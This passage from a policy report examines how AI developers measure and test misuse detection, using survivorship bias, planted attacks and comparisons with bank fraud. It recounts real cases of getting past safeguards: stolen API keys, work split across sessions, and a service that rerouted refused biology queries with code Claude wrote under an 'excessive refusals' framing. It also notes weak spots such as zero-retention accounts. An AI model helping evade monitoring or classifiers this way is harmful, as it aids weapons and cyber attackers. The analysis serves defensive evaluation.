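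The framework puts external reporting last and bases it on information gathered during the investigation and repair. Under a 24-hour deadline, staff might have to report before they understand what happened. The published description sets no time limits for triage or containment, so an outsider can't use the framework to estimate R. The internal plan may contain some, but only exercises or real incidents would show whether staff keep to the plan.

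### Whether the risk of being caught deters people

A developer might also hope that its responses will deter misuse, but this depends heavily on what happens to the people it catches. Suppose a fraudster makes $1,000 from each account before the developer bans it, and a replacement costs $50. Bans won't deter this person, even if the developer eventually finds every account. But if each account also carried a one in twenty chance of prosecution, and the fraudster would pay $100,000 to avoid being prosecuted, the expected cost per account would rise by $5,000 and the fraud would no longer be worthwhile.

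Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the police, so a developer that rarely refers anyone to them can't claim much of it. A high referral threshold therefore reduces deterrence, but a developer could set a lower one for fraud and hacking, which often leave evidence of a crime in the logs, than for violent talk. Even frequent referrals would do little to deter spies whose own government protects them, or someone who expects to die in the attack.

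Deterrence is also hard to measure, because people who decide against an attempt leave nothing in the logs. If a developer sees fewer attempts after announcing a stricter policy, some attackers may have given up, but others may have learned to hide or gone to another company.

### Where banned users go

Suppose a developer bans 100 attackers. Forty give up, 30 open new accounts that the developer doesn't notice, and 30 move to another company's model that gives them half as much help. The bans have removed 55 per cent of the help these people were getting from AI, but the developer has recorded 100 successful responses.

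The developer's own safety case could reasonably claim a better figure, 70 per cent, because the 30 who switched no longer get any uplift from this developer. A government that cares about the number of attacks, whichever model the attackers use, should prefer the 55 per cent figure.

Developers can do more about new accounts than about any other part of this problem. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of returning users and to concentrate on the most dangerous ones. Identity checks would make returning harder, but they don't stop people who steal keys from legitimate customers, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's reports did. Where a banned user is likely to return, the ban is best counted as a delay, as Clymer and colleagues do.

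When a user moves to another model, the developer can no longer monitor them. Investigators may therefore want to leave a suspicious account open and watch it, perhaps while giving it less helpful answers. That could reveal accomplices or a target, but if the user then hurt someone, the developer would have kept serving a person it already suspected.

Developers could track attackers across services by sharing the names, payment details or device identifiers of people they ban. This would help against someone who signs up with another company after being banned. But developers also ban honest users by mistake, and with a shared list, one company's error could lock them out of every company that uses it.

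## Testing claimed detection rates and times

If a developer measures how quickly it catches attackers using only the ones it has caught, poor detection can look fast, because the records leave out everyone it missed. Anthropic's published cases have this problem, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

### What records of caught attackers leave out

Suppose 100 people misuse a model over a year. The developer finds 30 of them, half within four days, and never notices the other 70. It can truthfully report a median time to detection of four days, even though it found only about 15 of the 100 attackers that quickly. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from only the cases that passed some filter. Here the filter is detection, so the sample favours attackers who were easy to find.

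Recent cases distort the figures further. Suppose detection times follow the exponential curve used earlier, with a true median of 60 days. Of the attackers who started in the past 30 days, the developer will have found about 15 per cent, with a median detection time of about eight days, because the slower detections haven't happened yet. If misuse is growing quickly, many attackers will be recent, so the records will overrepresent fast detections.

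Statisticians call a lifetime censored when they know only that it lasted at least a certain time. If an engineer tests 100 light bulbs for a month and 70 are still burning at the end, averaging the lifetimes of the 30 that failed would underestimate how long the bulbs last. Standard methods, such as the one Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, can also use the fact that the other 70 lasted at least a month. The developer has a harder problem than the engineer because it doesn't know how many attackers remain undetected.

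The same problem makes it hard to interpret the lack of Fable and Mythos cases in Anthropic's September report. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes one exception, a campaign to copy a model's abilities. Even if the report had covered everything Anthropic found, what the lack of cases shows would depend on the detection rate. If Anthropic detects half of all attackers, the chance that five attackers would all go undetected is 3 per cent. If it detects one in 20, the chance that 50 attackers would all go undetected is 8 per cent.

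### Planting misuse that the reviewers don't know about

The developer can get around this problem by hiring testers to misuse the model. It hides their identities from the reviewers and records which ones the reviewers find and when. Because the developer knows about every tester, including those the reviewers missed, it is in the same position as the engineer with the light bulbs.

If the reviewers detect 59 out of 59 independent planted attacks, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least 95 per cent of attacks like those. A monitoring system that detects exactly 95 per cent would pass this test with a probability of

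0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A worse system would pass even less often. To support a claim of 99 per cent detection, the developer would need to test the system on 299 attacks and detect them all.

Even a system that detects 99 per cent of attacks has about a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 59 and failing this test. The developer could allow for one miss by planting 93 attacks, but it has to choose the number of attacks and the number of allowed misses beforehand. If it ran ten sets of 59 and published only the best, a system with a true rate of 95 per cent would have a 39 per cent chance of producing a perfect set.

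A safety case must show that attacks are stopped in time as well as detected, so each planted attack should have a deadline. The developer counts an attack as stopped only if the tester loses access before the deadline. Under that rule, stopping 59 out of 59 planted attacks supports a claim about the whole timing condition, D + R < H.

The attacks also have to be independent, which 59 rewordings of one jailbreak would not be. If six testers each run about ten attacks in their own style, and whether reviewers notice depends on the style, the developer has in effect tested six attackers. Catching all six supports a detection rate of only 61 per cent. Similarly, if 50 of the attacks are scams and nine are network break-ins, catching all nine break-ins supports a detection rate of only 72 per cent for that type of attack.

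No number of trials can show how the system handles attacks unlike the planted ones, so the choice of testers matters greatly. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, give them at least the information and resources that real attackers have, and pay them large sums for success. The testers would have to get past the model's refusals and avoid the monitoring. They should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to look strong.

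Some methods are illegal for testers to use, and Clymer and colleagues leave those to expert judgement. Using stolen keys is an important example because it appears often in Anthropic's cases. A developer could partly test this method by borrowing a key from a willing customer, so that the tester's requests arrive mixed with the customer's ordinary traffic.

Reviewers who know that a test is running may read alerts more carefully than usual. The testers' accounts therefore need normal payment details and perhaps some weeks of harmless use. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the testers, so that nobody reports them to the police.

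### What bounty hunters can test

Anthropic similarly planned, in its ASL-3 report, to run its monitoring classifiers on its bug bounty systems to continuously assess how well the classifiers identified people bypassing its defences. This was still a plan in May 2025, and the report gives no detection rate.

Bounty hunters are useful for testing detection because they invent attacks that the developer hasn't thought of, and because the developer knows what they are trying to do. But they want a reward for a jailbreak and have no particular reason to hide. Anthropic calculated that its top payment of $26,000 would come to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find. It could make the test more realistic by paying part of that sum for each day the hunter stays unnoticed. It would also need to put the hunters' alerts in the ordinary review queue, or the test would cover only the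 classifiers.

Anthropic may already have the data for another test of this kind. After it discovered that its biological classifiers hadn't been running on contractors' conversations, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search those conversations. The Next Web reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

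Those red-teaming transcripts can serve as planted attacks. If Anthropic published how many of them were harmful, readers could calculate what share the search found and judge how much reassurance to take from the 62.

The setting that turned off blocking on the contractor platforms also turned off logging, so nothing the classifiers would have flagged reached a reviewer. Sending one harmful test message a week on each platform would have revealed this in the first week, instead of after eleven months. However, Anthropic later acknowledged that its February risk report hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk, so they might not have been included in any testing.

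### Comparing two ways of finding attackers

Planted attacks measure how well a developer detects its own testers, who may not resemble real attackers. The developer can estimate how many real attackers it misses by comparing two detection channels, such as a classifier and outside tips.

Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one channel finds 40 attackers, the other finds 30, and 12 of these are the same people, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is:

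40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The first channel found 12 of the second channel's 30 attackers, or 40 per cent. If it found 40 per cent of all attackers, its 40 cases imply a total of 100. Together the channels found 58 attackers, so both missed about 42. With only 12 shared cases, the estimate is rough. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 70 to 140.

The calculation assumes that being found by one channel doesn't change an attacker's chance of being found by the other. But both channels will probably find the careless attackers and miss the careful ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If there are 100 attackers but the channels share 20 cases instead of 12, the estimate falls to 60. The developer would think it had missed 10 attackers when it had missed 50.

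In the worst case, neither channel can detect some of the attackers, and the estimate omits them. If another 100 attackers wrote in a code that neither channel could recognise, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 12 and the estimate would still be 100, but the developer would have missed 142 people.

Two classifiers trained on the same examples are therefore a poor pair. A classifier and reports from victims are better, since a victim notices the damage however the attacker phrased the requests. But if one channel finds mostly hackers and the other mostly scammers, they will share few cases and the estimate will be too high. The same happens if one channel leads to a ban before the other can find the attacker, so the developer should run its classifier on the stored conversations of people it learned about from tips.

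Correlation usually makes the estimated total number of attackers too low, so the method is better at refuting a claimed detection rate than supporting one. If a developer claims to detect 95 per cent of attackers, but the estimate based on its own two channels is that it found 58 out of 100, the claim is doubtful. Anthropic could try this with the 832 banned hacking accounts it has studied, if it recorded which accounts its automated safeguards found and which its investigators found.

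### Timing the whole response

Developers also need to practise responding to misuse, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. They should time the practice from the attacker's first harmful request, because timing it from the alert can leave out most of the period in which the attacker had access. The Next Web describes a second incident on Anthropic's contractor platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026. By then the access had been open for several weeks, including about two weeks in which it covered Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking requests.

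An exercise that began with the tip would have recorded an excellent response, but it would have had to begin with the contractors' first use of the key to show that the developer depended on somebody else to notice.

The exercises should also cover linked accounts. Suppose a tester with five accounts starts work at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. An analyst bans one account at 4 a.m., but the colleague who can link accounts through payment details comes in on Monday and closes the other four by noon. The full response took 58 hours, even though the first ban took only two. A simulated break-in should also include someone who plays the victim's security team and doesn't answer the first email.

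A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week. If attackers start at random times, about three-quarters of them start when the office is closed, so the same share of the exercises should start then too. Some exercises should take place while part of the monitoring is down. For example, the developer could turn off logging for a group of test accounts without warning the monitoring team, then time how long the team takes to notice.

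Full exercises are expensive, and few developers will run 59 of them. Ten successes in ten exercises support only the claim that the chance of meeting the deadline is at least 74 per cent. But even one exercise can reveal a flaw in the response plan, such as having no deputy to suspend the model when the person with that authority is asleep.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and Clymer and colleagues follow them. The developer first states its requirements, which cover what the safeguards must achieve and against which attackers. It then describes the safeguards, evaluates them before and after release, and assembles the evidence into a safety case. If the developer claims to detect misuse, the requirements must include a deadline for detection, because otherwise nobody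 can say whether a planted attack succeeded.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends connecting test results to thresholds, so that a developer can use them to decide on release and access. It also recommends measuring risk continuously after release, which a single round of planted attacks before launch can't do.

A reviewer should ask for the whole distribution of results. For instance, the developer could report what share of planted attacks it stopped within one hour, one day, one week and one month, and what share it never stopped. It should report this separately for each type of harm and each product, including products that run on another company's platform. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic said it had documented its safeguards on such platforms internally but was keeping the details confidential.

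The developer needs to report a separate detection rate for zero-retention accounts, whose conversations aren't stored. A developer might detect 95 per cent of planted attacks from ordinary accounts but only 40 per cent from zero-retention accounts. If a tenth of the planted attacks come from zero-retention accounts, the overall detection rate is nearly 90 per cent. But an attacker who can get a zero-retention account will choose one, and if all attackers did, the detection rate would be 40 per cent.

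The reviewer should also ask what results would make the developer withdraw its claim. The developer needs to specify them before testing, because after a bad result it is easy to find reasons why it doesn't count. The figures below are invented.

| What the developer measures | Result that withdraws the claim |
|---|---|
| Planted attacks stopped before their deadline, for each type of harm | More than one miss in 93 |
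| Age of the oldest unread alert | More than two days |
| Test messages that reach the logs on every route to the model | Any route silent for a week |
| Attackers first reported by outsiders | More than a third of confirmed cases in a quarter |
| Full response exercises | Any that overruns the deadline |

Withdrawing the claim should have a definite consequence, such as stricter blocking or restricted access until the developer passes the tests again.

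Anthropic's policy at the time of the ASL-3 report required it to "prespecify empirical evidence" showing that its system was operating within the accepted range of risk. The report lists seven things to watch, including leaked credentials, differences between products and the number of active bounty hunters. If Anthropic learned of a "meaningful change" that could materially weaken its argument, a senior official would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

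Staff can use that list to decide where to look, but most of its items have no figures in the public version. The clearest exception is the forecast that public jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in five to ten. Anthropic wrote that it would consider costly remedies if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently". It didn't say how much more frequently, so people would have to decide after the fact, possibly while a popular product was at stake.

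### Letting outsiders check

An outside reviewer has less to lose from a bad result. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It then published an updated review alongside the original to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report, which is much less than a reviewer would need to test a detection rate. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

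Anthropic did use that right the following month, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence it had been unable to discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement about it.

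To test a detection claim, an outside reviewer should choose the planted attacks and their starting times, keep the list of testers, and see every result. The developer has good reasons to keep some of this from the public. If it published the 40 per cent figure for zero-retention accounts, attackers would learn which credentials to steal. But publishing that the reviewer planted 60 attacks, and that the developer stopped 57 of them before their deadlines, would help attackers very little.

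## Why fraud detection can tolerate late discovery

Banks discover a good deal of card fraud only after the thief has the goods, yet cards remain popular and profitable. Banks can tolerate late discovery because of particular features of card payments that most AI misuse lacks. An AI developer might still cite card fraud as evidence that detection can work even when it comes late, and the comparison is fair in one respect, since banks also have to find a few criminals among millions of honest customers.

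### From purchase to refund

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy £130 trainers online. The shop's payment request goes to the bank that issued the card, where a model scores the risk of fraud in a fraction of a second from details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the customer's habits. The bank then approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer to confirm it, for example with a one-time code. This step prevents much of the attempted fraud. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), British banks stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, about 69 per cent of attempted fraud by value, while £595 million got through.

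If the bank approves the payment, its software keeps monitoring the account. Buying four pairs of trainers in an hour looks abnormal, even though buying one pair doesn't. The bank can then block the card and ask the customer about the purchases, and the shop may still have time to cancel the delivery.

If the software doesn't flag a fraudulent payment, the customer may see it on a statement and dispute it. British customers have up to 13 months to report a payment they didn't authorise, and the bank must normally refund them by the end of the next business day. The bank may then recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's rules. The shop can contest this, for instance by showing that it made an extra identity check.

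Finally, the bank records the payment as fraud and uses this label to help retrain the model that missed it. The labels contain errors, because some customers dispute purchases they really made and others never check their statements. But most labels come from someone who knows whether the payment was genuine.

### How much payment fraud costs

The British figure below comes from UK Finance. The French figures come from the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of OSMP, a payment-security observatory chaired by a deputy governor of the French central bank. The American figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. The European figure comes from a joint report by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank, as summarised by the EBA (2025).

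| Payments | Year | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| British cards | 2025 | 0.057% |
| French cards | 2025 | 0.047% |
| French cards, internet purchases only | 2025 | 0.124% |
| American debit and prepaid cards from large issuers | 2023 | 0.176% |
| French instant transfers | 2025 | 0.041% |
| French transfers of all kinds | 2025 | 0.0015% |
| All payments in the European Economic Area | 2024 | About 0.002% |

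The last two rates are low partly because companies and governments send very large transfers, which increase the total value of payments without adding much fraud. The countries also collect their data differently, so small differences between their rates mean little.

Fraud rates don't always fall as detection improves. The British card rate fell from 0.084 per cent in 2016 to 0.057 per cent in 2025, but the American rate more than doubled, from 0.078 per cent in 2011 to 0.176 per cent in 2023. Even at the 2023 rate, fraud cost roughly 8 cents on the average American debit purchase of about $46. Merchants bore half of the losses, issuers 28 per cent and cardholders 22 per cent.

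### Why banks can afford to find out late

A card's spending limit caps the loss. If a thief spends £150 a day on a card with £1,500 left, the money runs out after ten days, so the loss is the same whether the customer notices on day 11 or day 40. Actual losses are usually much smaller. The average British card fraud cost £158 in 2025, down from £410 in 2015.

An AI developer can also set limits, such as a maximum number of messages per account per day. These work reasonably well when the harm grows with the amount of text, as it does with scam messages. But a maximum of 50 messages a day does not limit the damage from a virus that the user finished within those 50 messages.

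A bank can also give the money back. UK Finance reports that banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. The customer ends up roughly where they started, although the thief keeps the trainers and somebody else bears the cost. Money is unusual in this way, because any £130 can replace the £130 that was stolen. If an attacker publishes a hospital's patient records, the AI developer could pay compensation, but it couldn't make the records secret again.

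The cost of card fraud is also easy to spread. Of the 8 cents in the American example, the card issuer bears a little over 2. A large issuer also receives a fee of 22 to 24 cents on most purchases, so it can treat fraud as a running cost. This works because millions of small, mostly separate losses add up to a predictable total.

Losses from rare disasters are much harder to cover this way. Suppose an AI system has a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone cause £100 billion of damage. The expected loss is £100 million a year, about a sixth of what Britain loses to card fraud. But a fund that collected £100 million a year would have only £1 billion after ten years, enough to cover 1 per cent of the damage. An insurer could pool this risk with others, but AI incidents may not be independent, because a single universal jailbreak could cause many of them at once.

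The victim of card fraud is also likely to report it, because the account holder receives a list of payments and has a financial reason to dispute any they didn't make. In most AI misuse, the account holder is the attacker and has no reason to report it. A hospital will notice that its files are locked, but it may not know whether the attacker used an AI system, let alone whose. It will probably report the attack to the police rather than to the developer.

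Stolen API keys are the closest equivalent to stolen cards, because the key's owner is an innocent customer who can check the bill. A developer could help by sending customers itemised records and alerts about unusual use. But a company that makes many requests may not notice a thief's among them, and the bill shows only the charges for the thief's use of the model, not any harm that resulted.

Finally, card fraud is common enough to supply plenty of labelled examples. British banks confirmed 3.78 million cases in 2025, or more than 10,000 a day. At that rate, they confirm 832 cases in about two hours, which matches the number of hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues studied from a year of Anthropic's bans. If a new type of fraud hits 100 cardholders a day and a bank needs a month of reports to learn to recognise it, the fraud in that month costs about £474,000 at the average loss, which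 a large bank can afford.

A developer trying to detect misuse of its models for biological weapons hopes never to have a confirmed case. It has to train its classifiers on examples from experts and red teams, because it can't wait until people are harmed to find out what the classifiers miss. It has many more examples of common misuse such as spam, but most of the labels come from its own classifiers and investigators, so the attackers they miss may never appear in the training data.

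### Transfers that are hard to recall

Bank transfers lack some of these advantages. A British transfer usually arrives within seconds, and a criminal can immediately move the money through a chain of other accounts. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks the victim into making the transfer, for example by posing as an investment firm. The payment comes from the real customer on their usual phone, so the signs that reveal a stolen card may be absent.

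UK Finance counted £576 million in losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025. The average case cost about £2,300, nearly 15 times as much as the average card fraud, and victims got back 61 per cent of the total. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority. Instant transfers in France have a slightly lower fraud rate than cards, but that rate is a poor guide to how much a victim stands to lose.

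Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- The victim's bank must pay within five business days, with some exceptions.
- The sending and receiving banks each bear half of the cost.
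- Victims have 13 months to claim, and a bank can refuse if they were too careless, unless they were vulnerable.
- The rules exclude international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

Most victims who qualify get their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rules, reports that firms reimbursed 88 per cent of the money lost in the first 18 months, or £316 million, and closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days (PSR, 2026). Frontier Economics, which also counted scams outside the rules, found that the share reimbursed rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, though some of that gap comes from differences in record-keeping.

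The 50:50 split was meant to prevent scams as well as compensate victims. Before the split, the bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams was about 21 per cent lower after the rules began than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. Fraud prevention and administration cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

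That benefit is uncertain. Scams involving international payments rose, and if the rules caused the rise, they added £39 million a year in losses. After also allowing for a likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported, Frontier Economics put the net benefit at between minus £4 million and £8 million. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Fraud fell most at firms that had the most beforehand, which fits with the new incentives working, but firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

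UK Finance's figures seem to contradict the evaluation, because they show APP losses rising by 19 per cent in 2025. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Someone who paid into a fake investment fund in 2023 might not realise it was a scam until 2025. The 21 per cent fall therefore can't account for recent scams that victims hadn't yet noticed. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rules for December 2026.

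Reimbursement helps the victim but leaves the criminal with the money, so banks have also added checks and delays before sending transfers. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed a British bank to hold a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. If the customer orders a transfer on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish those grounds and can hold the money until the end of Friday. Previously it had to complete the transfer by the end of Tuesday. The bank must tell the customer about the hold and cover any resulting interest or charges.

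A hold increases H, the time to irreversible harm in the timing condition, from seconds to as much as four business days, which gives a bank employee time to phone the customer. It will also delay some honest people's payments that they needed to make that day. The effect of holds on fraud is unclear because Frontier Economics did not evaluate them separately. They began in the same month as the reimbursement rules, so some of the fall in scams may be due to the holds.

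Banks also check whether the name a customer enters matches the account that will receive the money. France introduced this check in October 2025 and added a national file of suspicious accounts in May 2026, OSMP reports. The check works best when a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor. In Britain, scams of that kind fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. But losses to investment scams, in which the victim intends to pay the criminal's account, rose by 40 per cent in 2025. Romance scams give banks more chances to intervene because they average 9.7 payments each.

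An AI developer could copy the hold for its riskiest outputs. If a user asks an agent to run code against somebody else's server, the developer could pause the task until a reviewer has checked that the owner agreed. Because the pause would prevent misuse, the safety case would no longer depend on catching the user afterwards. Pausing would be practical for only a small share of requests, because people use these systems for their speed.

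### Theft by employees

Occupational fraud, in which people steal from their own employer, resembles AI misuse more closely than card fraud does. The thief has legitimate access, and no victim receives a list of the thief's transactions as a cardholder would, so discovery is slow. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $104,000.

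| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

ACFE calculates that each extra month of a fraud costs the employer $9,400. The real effect of delay is probably smaller, because longer frauds tend to be committed by owners and executives, who also steal faster. Their frauds lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and cost $50,000. At the employees' typical rate of $6,300 a month, a 23-month fraud would have cost about $145,000, so much of the difference comes from how fast executives can steal. Data on AI misuse could also overstate the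 effect of delay if the attackers who stay hidden longest are the most capable.

How long a fraud lasts also varies with how the employer finds out. Frauds found through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those the employer learned of from the police. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of cases, more than any other method, and just over half of them came from other employees. An AI developer has no equivalent of these coworkers unless the attacker works for one of its business customers.

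By the time an employer discovers the fraud, the money is often gone. Employers recovered nothing in 56 per cent of cases and everything in only 15 per cent. Card customers do much better because the law requires their bank to refund them, whether or not anyone catches the thief.

The survey has the same survivorship bias as a developer's records of caught attackers, because it covers only known frauds. Each investigator described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, so the cases aren't a random sample of known frauds, and their median loss is probably higher than that of a typical fraud. The survey also included only cases where the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible.

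## Harms that detection and response cannot cover

Banks can afford to discover card fraud late mainly because they can refund the money. With other harms, a developer can rely on finding attackers afterwards only as far as five conditions hold:

- The misuse leaves enough evidence where the developer can see it.
- The serious harm comes late enough for the developer to detect and respond first.
- Any harm before detection is small or repairable.
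- Someone can interrupt what remains of the attack.
- The attacker can't simply continue elsewhere, for example with another company's model.

The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical attacker.

| Harm | Visible evidence | Serious harm comes late | Early harm small or repairable | Someone can interrupt the rest | Hard to continue elsewhere | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
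| Scams | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No | Losses grow day by day, and some victims get their money back |
| Influence campaigns | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | A new network needs time to build an audience |
| Data theft | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Thieves can copy records within hours, and nobody can make them secret again |
| Destructive cyberattacks | Partly | Partly | Only before launch | Only before launch | No | Preparation may take weeks, but the damage takes minutes |
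| Abusive sexual imagery | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | The picture itself is the harm |
| Targeted violence | Sometimes | Often | Yes | Yes, by the police | No | The attacker still has to act in person |
| Weapons knowledge | Rarely | Yes | No | Only by the authorities | No | The user keeps the answers after a ban |
| Copied or openly released model weights | No | Varies | No | No | No | The model runs on computers the developer can't see |

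Every row fails the condition about continuing elsewhere. As with banned users who switch to another company, this hurts the victims more than it weakens the developer's own safety case. A "no" in any other column directly undermines the safety case.

Detection is best suited to influence campaigns. Anthropic described nine in September 2026 and found that most of their content drew little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic can often spot a campaign while its operators are still choosing targets and creating fake personas. But the developer has less time to respond when a campaign already has an audience. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material that a local FM station broadcast every day, and Anthropic first learned of it from an outside research group.

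Backups can undo the damage from some destructive cyberattacks, but attackers can corrupt the backups too. The hacktivist who used stolen keys for a month also tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the infection back.

### Why stopping the attacker may not help

A sexual picture of a real person harms that person when the user makes it, or at the latest when the user shares it seconds later. The time to irreversible harm is close to zero, so no monitoring team can respond fast enough. Finding the user may prevent more pictures, but preventing the first one requires blocking or a model that can't make such pictures.

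*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, considers the science of preventing this harm comparatively mature. The main difficulties are getting companies to adopt common standards and making the safeguards hard to remove. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers' safety frameworks give less emphasis to intimate images made without consent than to risks such as weapons.

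Attacks on computer networks can finish before a developer responds, but a faster response can still limit the harm. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A developer that took two days to detect this and another day to respond could have protected only the last seven or eight. An automatic suspension could have protected many more.

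Sometimes the developer sees too little of the misuse to recognise it, or loses sight of it partway through. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that works without Claude, so Anthropic won't see how the group uses it.

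A developer sees even less of how people use a model they run themselves. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's logs or classifiers. Websites can stop hosting a dangerous model, which hinders casual users, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall the copies people already have. Clymer and colleagues mention that a developer might argue that an open release helps society protect itself, but they leave that argument aside.

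Finally, a developer may have plenty of time to respond before the harm occurs but no way to take back what the user has. Instructions for a weapon are the most serious example, but users can also copy a model's abilities. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which used the answers to train its own models. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned accounts, but Alibaba could keep the answers it had collected. Anthropic's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. According to Anthropic's research, such a model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either.

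### Five biological cases

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. A military institute was to carry out the research. The request came through a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the network that disguised the users' location, and told government authorities and other AI companies.

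The operator returned within days. It changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and added an automatic test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented the task as fixing excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results. Anthropic had detected the first request immediately, but its response did not end the project or even its use of Claude. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't say whether the alternative model answered the questions Claude refused.

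Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan bird flu experiments. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help. In this case, prevention limited the harm that could happen before detection.

The third case took far less time. More than a dozen unrelated customers of another reseller exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for virus research, from the central hypothesis to the contingency plans. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

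Nightly monitoring would usually examine such a conversation hours after the user had the finished document. The case shows how much planning help a model can give in one sitting, though a grant application isn't a weapon and the research it proposes would take far longer than an hour. Anthropic's ASL-3 report offered weaker assurance for such brief interactions.

The last two researchers worked on toxins, mostly with stated medical aims, and Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through. This was deliberate, since the classifiers are meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned these researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, so someone doing the same work in a supported country might have kept their account. ABC News's headline said that Anthropic had blocked the misuse, which describes the first request much better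 than these two projects.

### Why the conversations didn't reveal intent

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that nobody can determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institutions were affiliated with, and whether there was other evidence that the country had such a programme. A developer would find little of this information in a chat log.

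Koblentz also thought the researchers' efforts to get around Anthropic's restrictions were ambiguous, because they might have wanted either to keep the work secret or to have the best tools for their careers. He added that a military institute isn't suspicious in itself, because the American military also studies diseases that threaten its troops.

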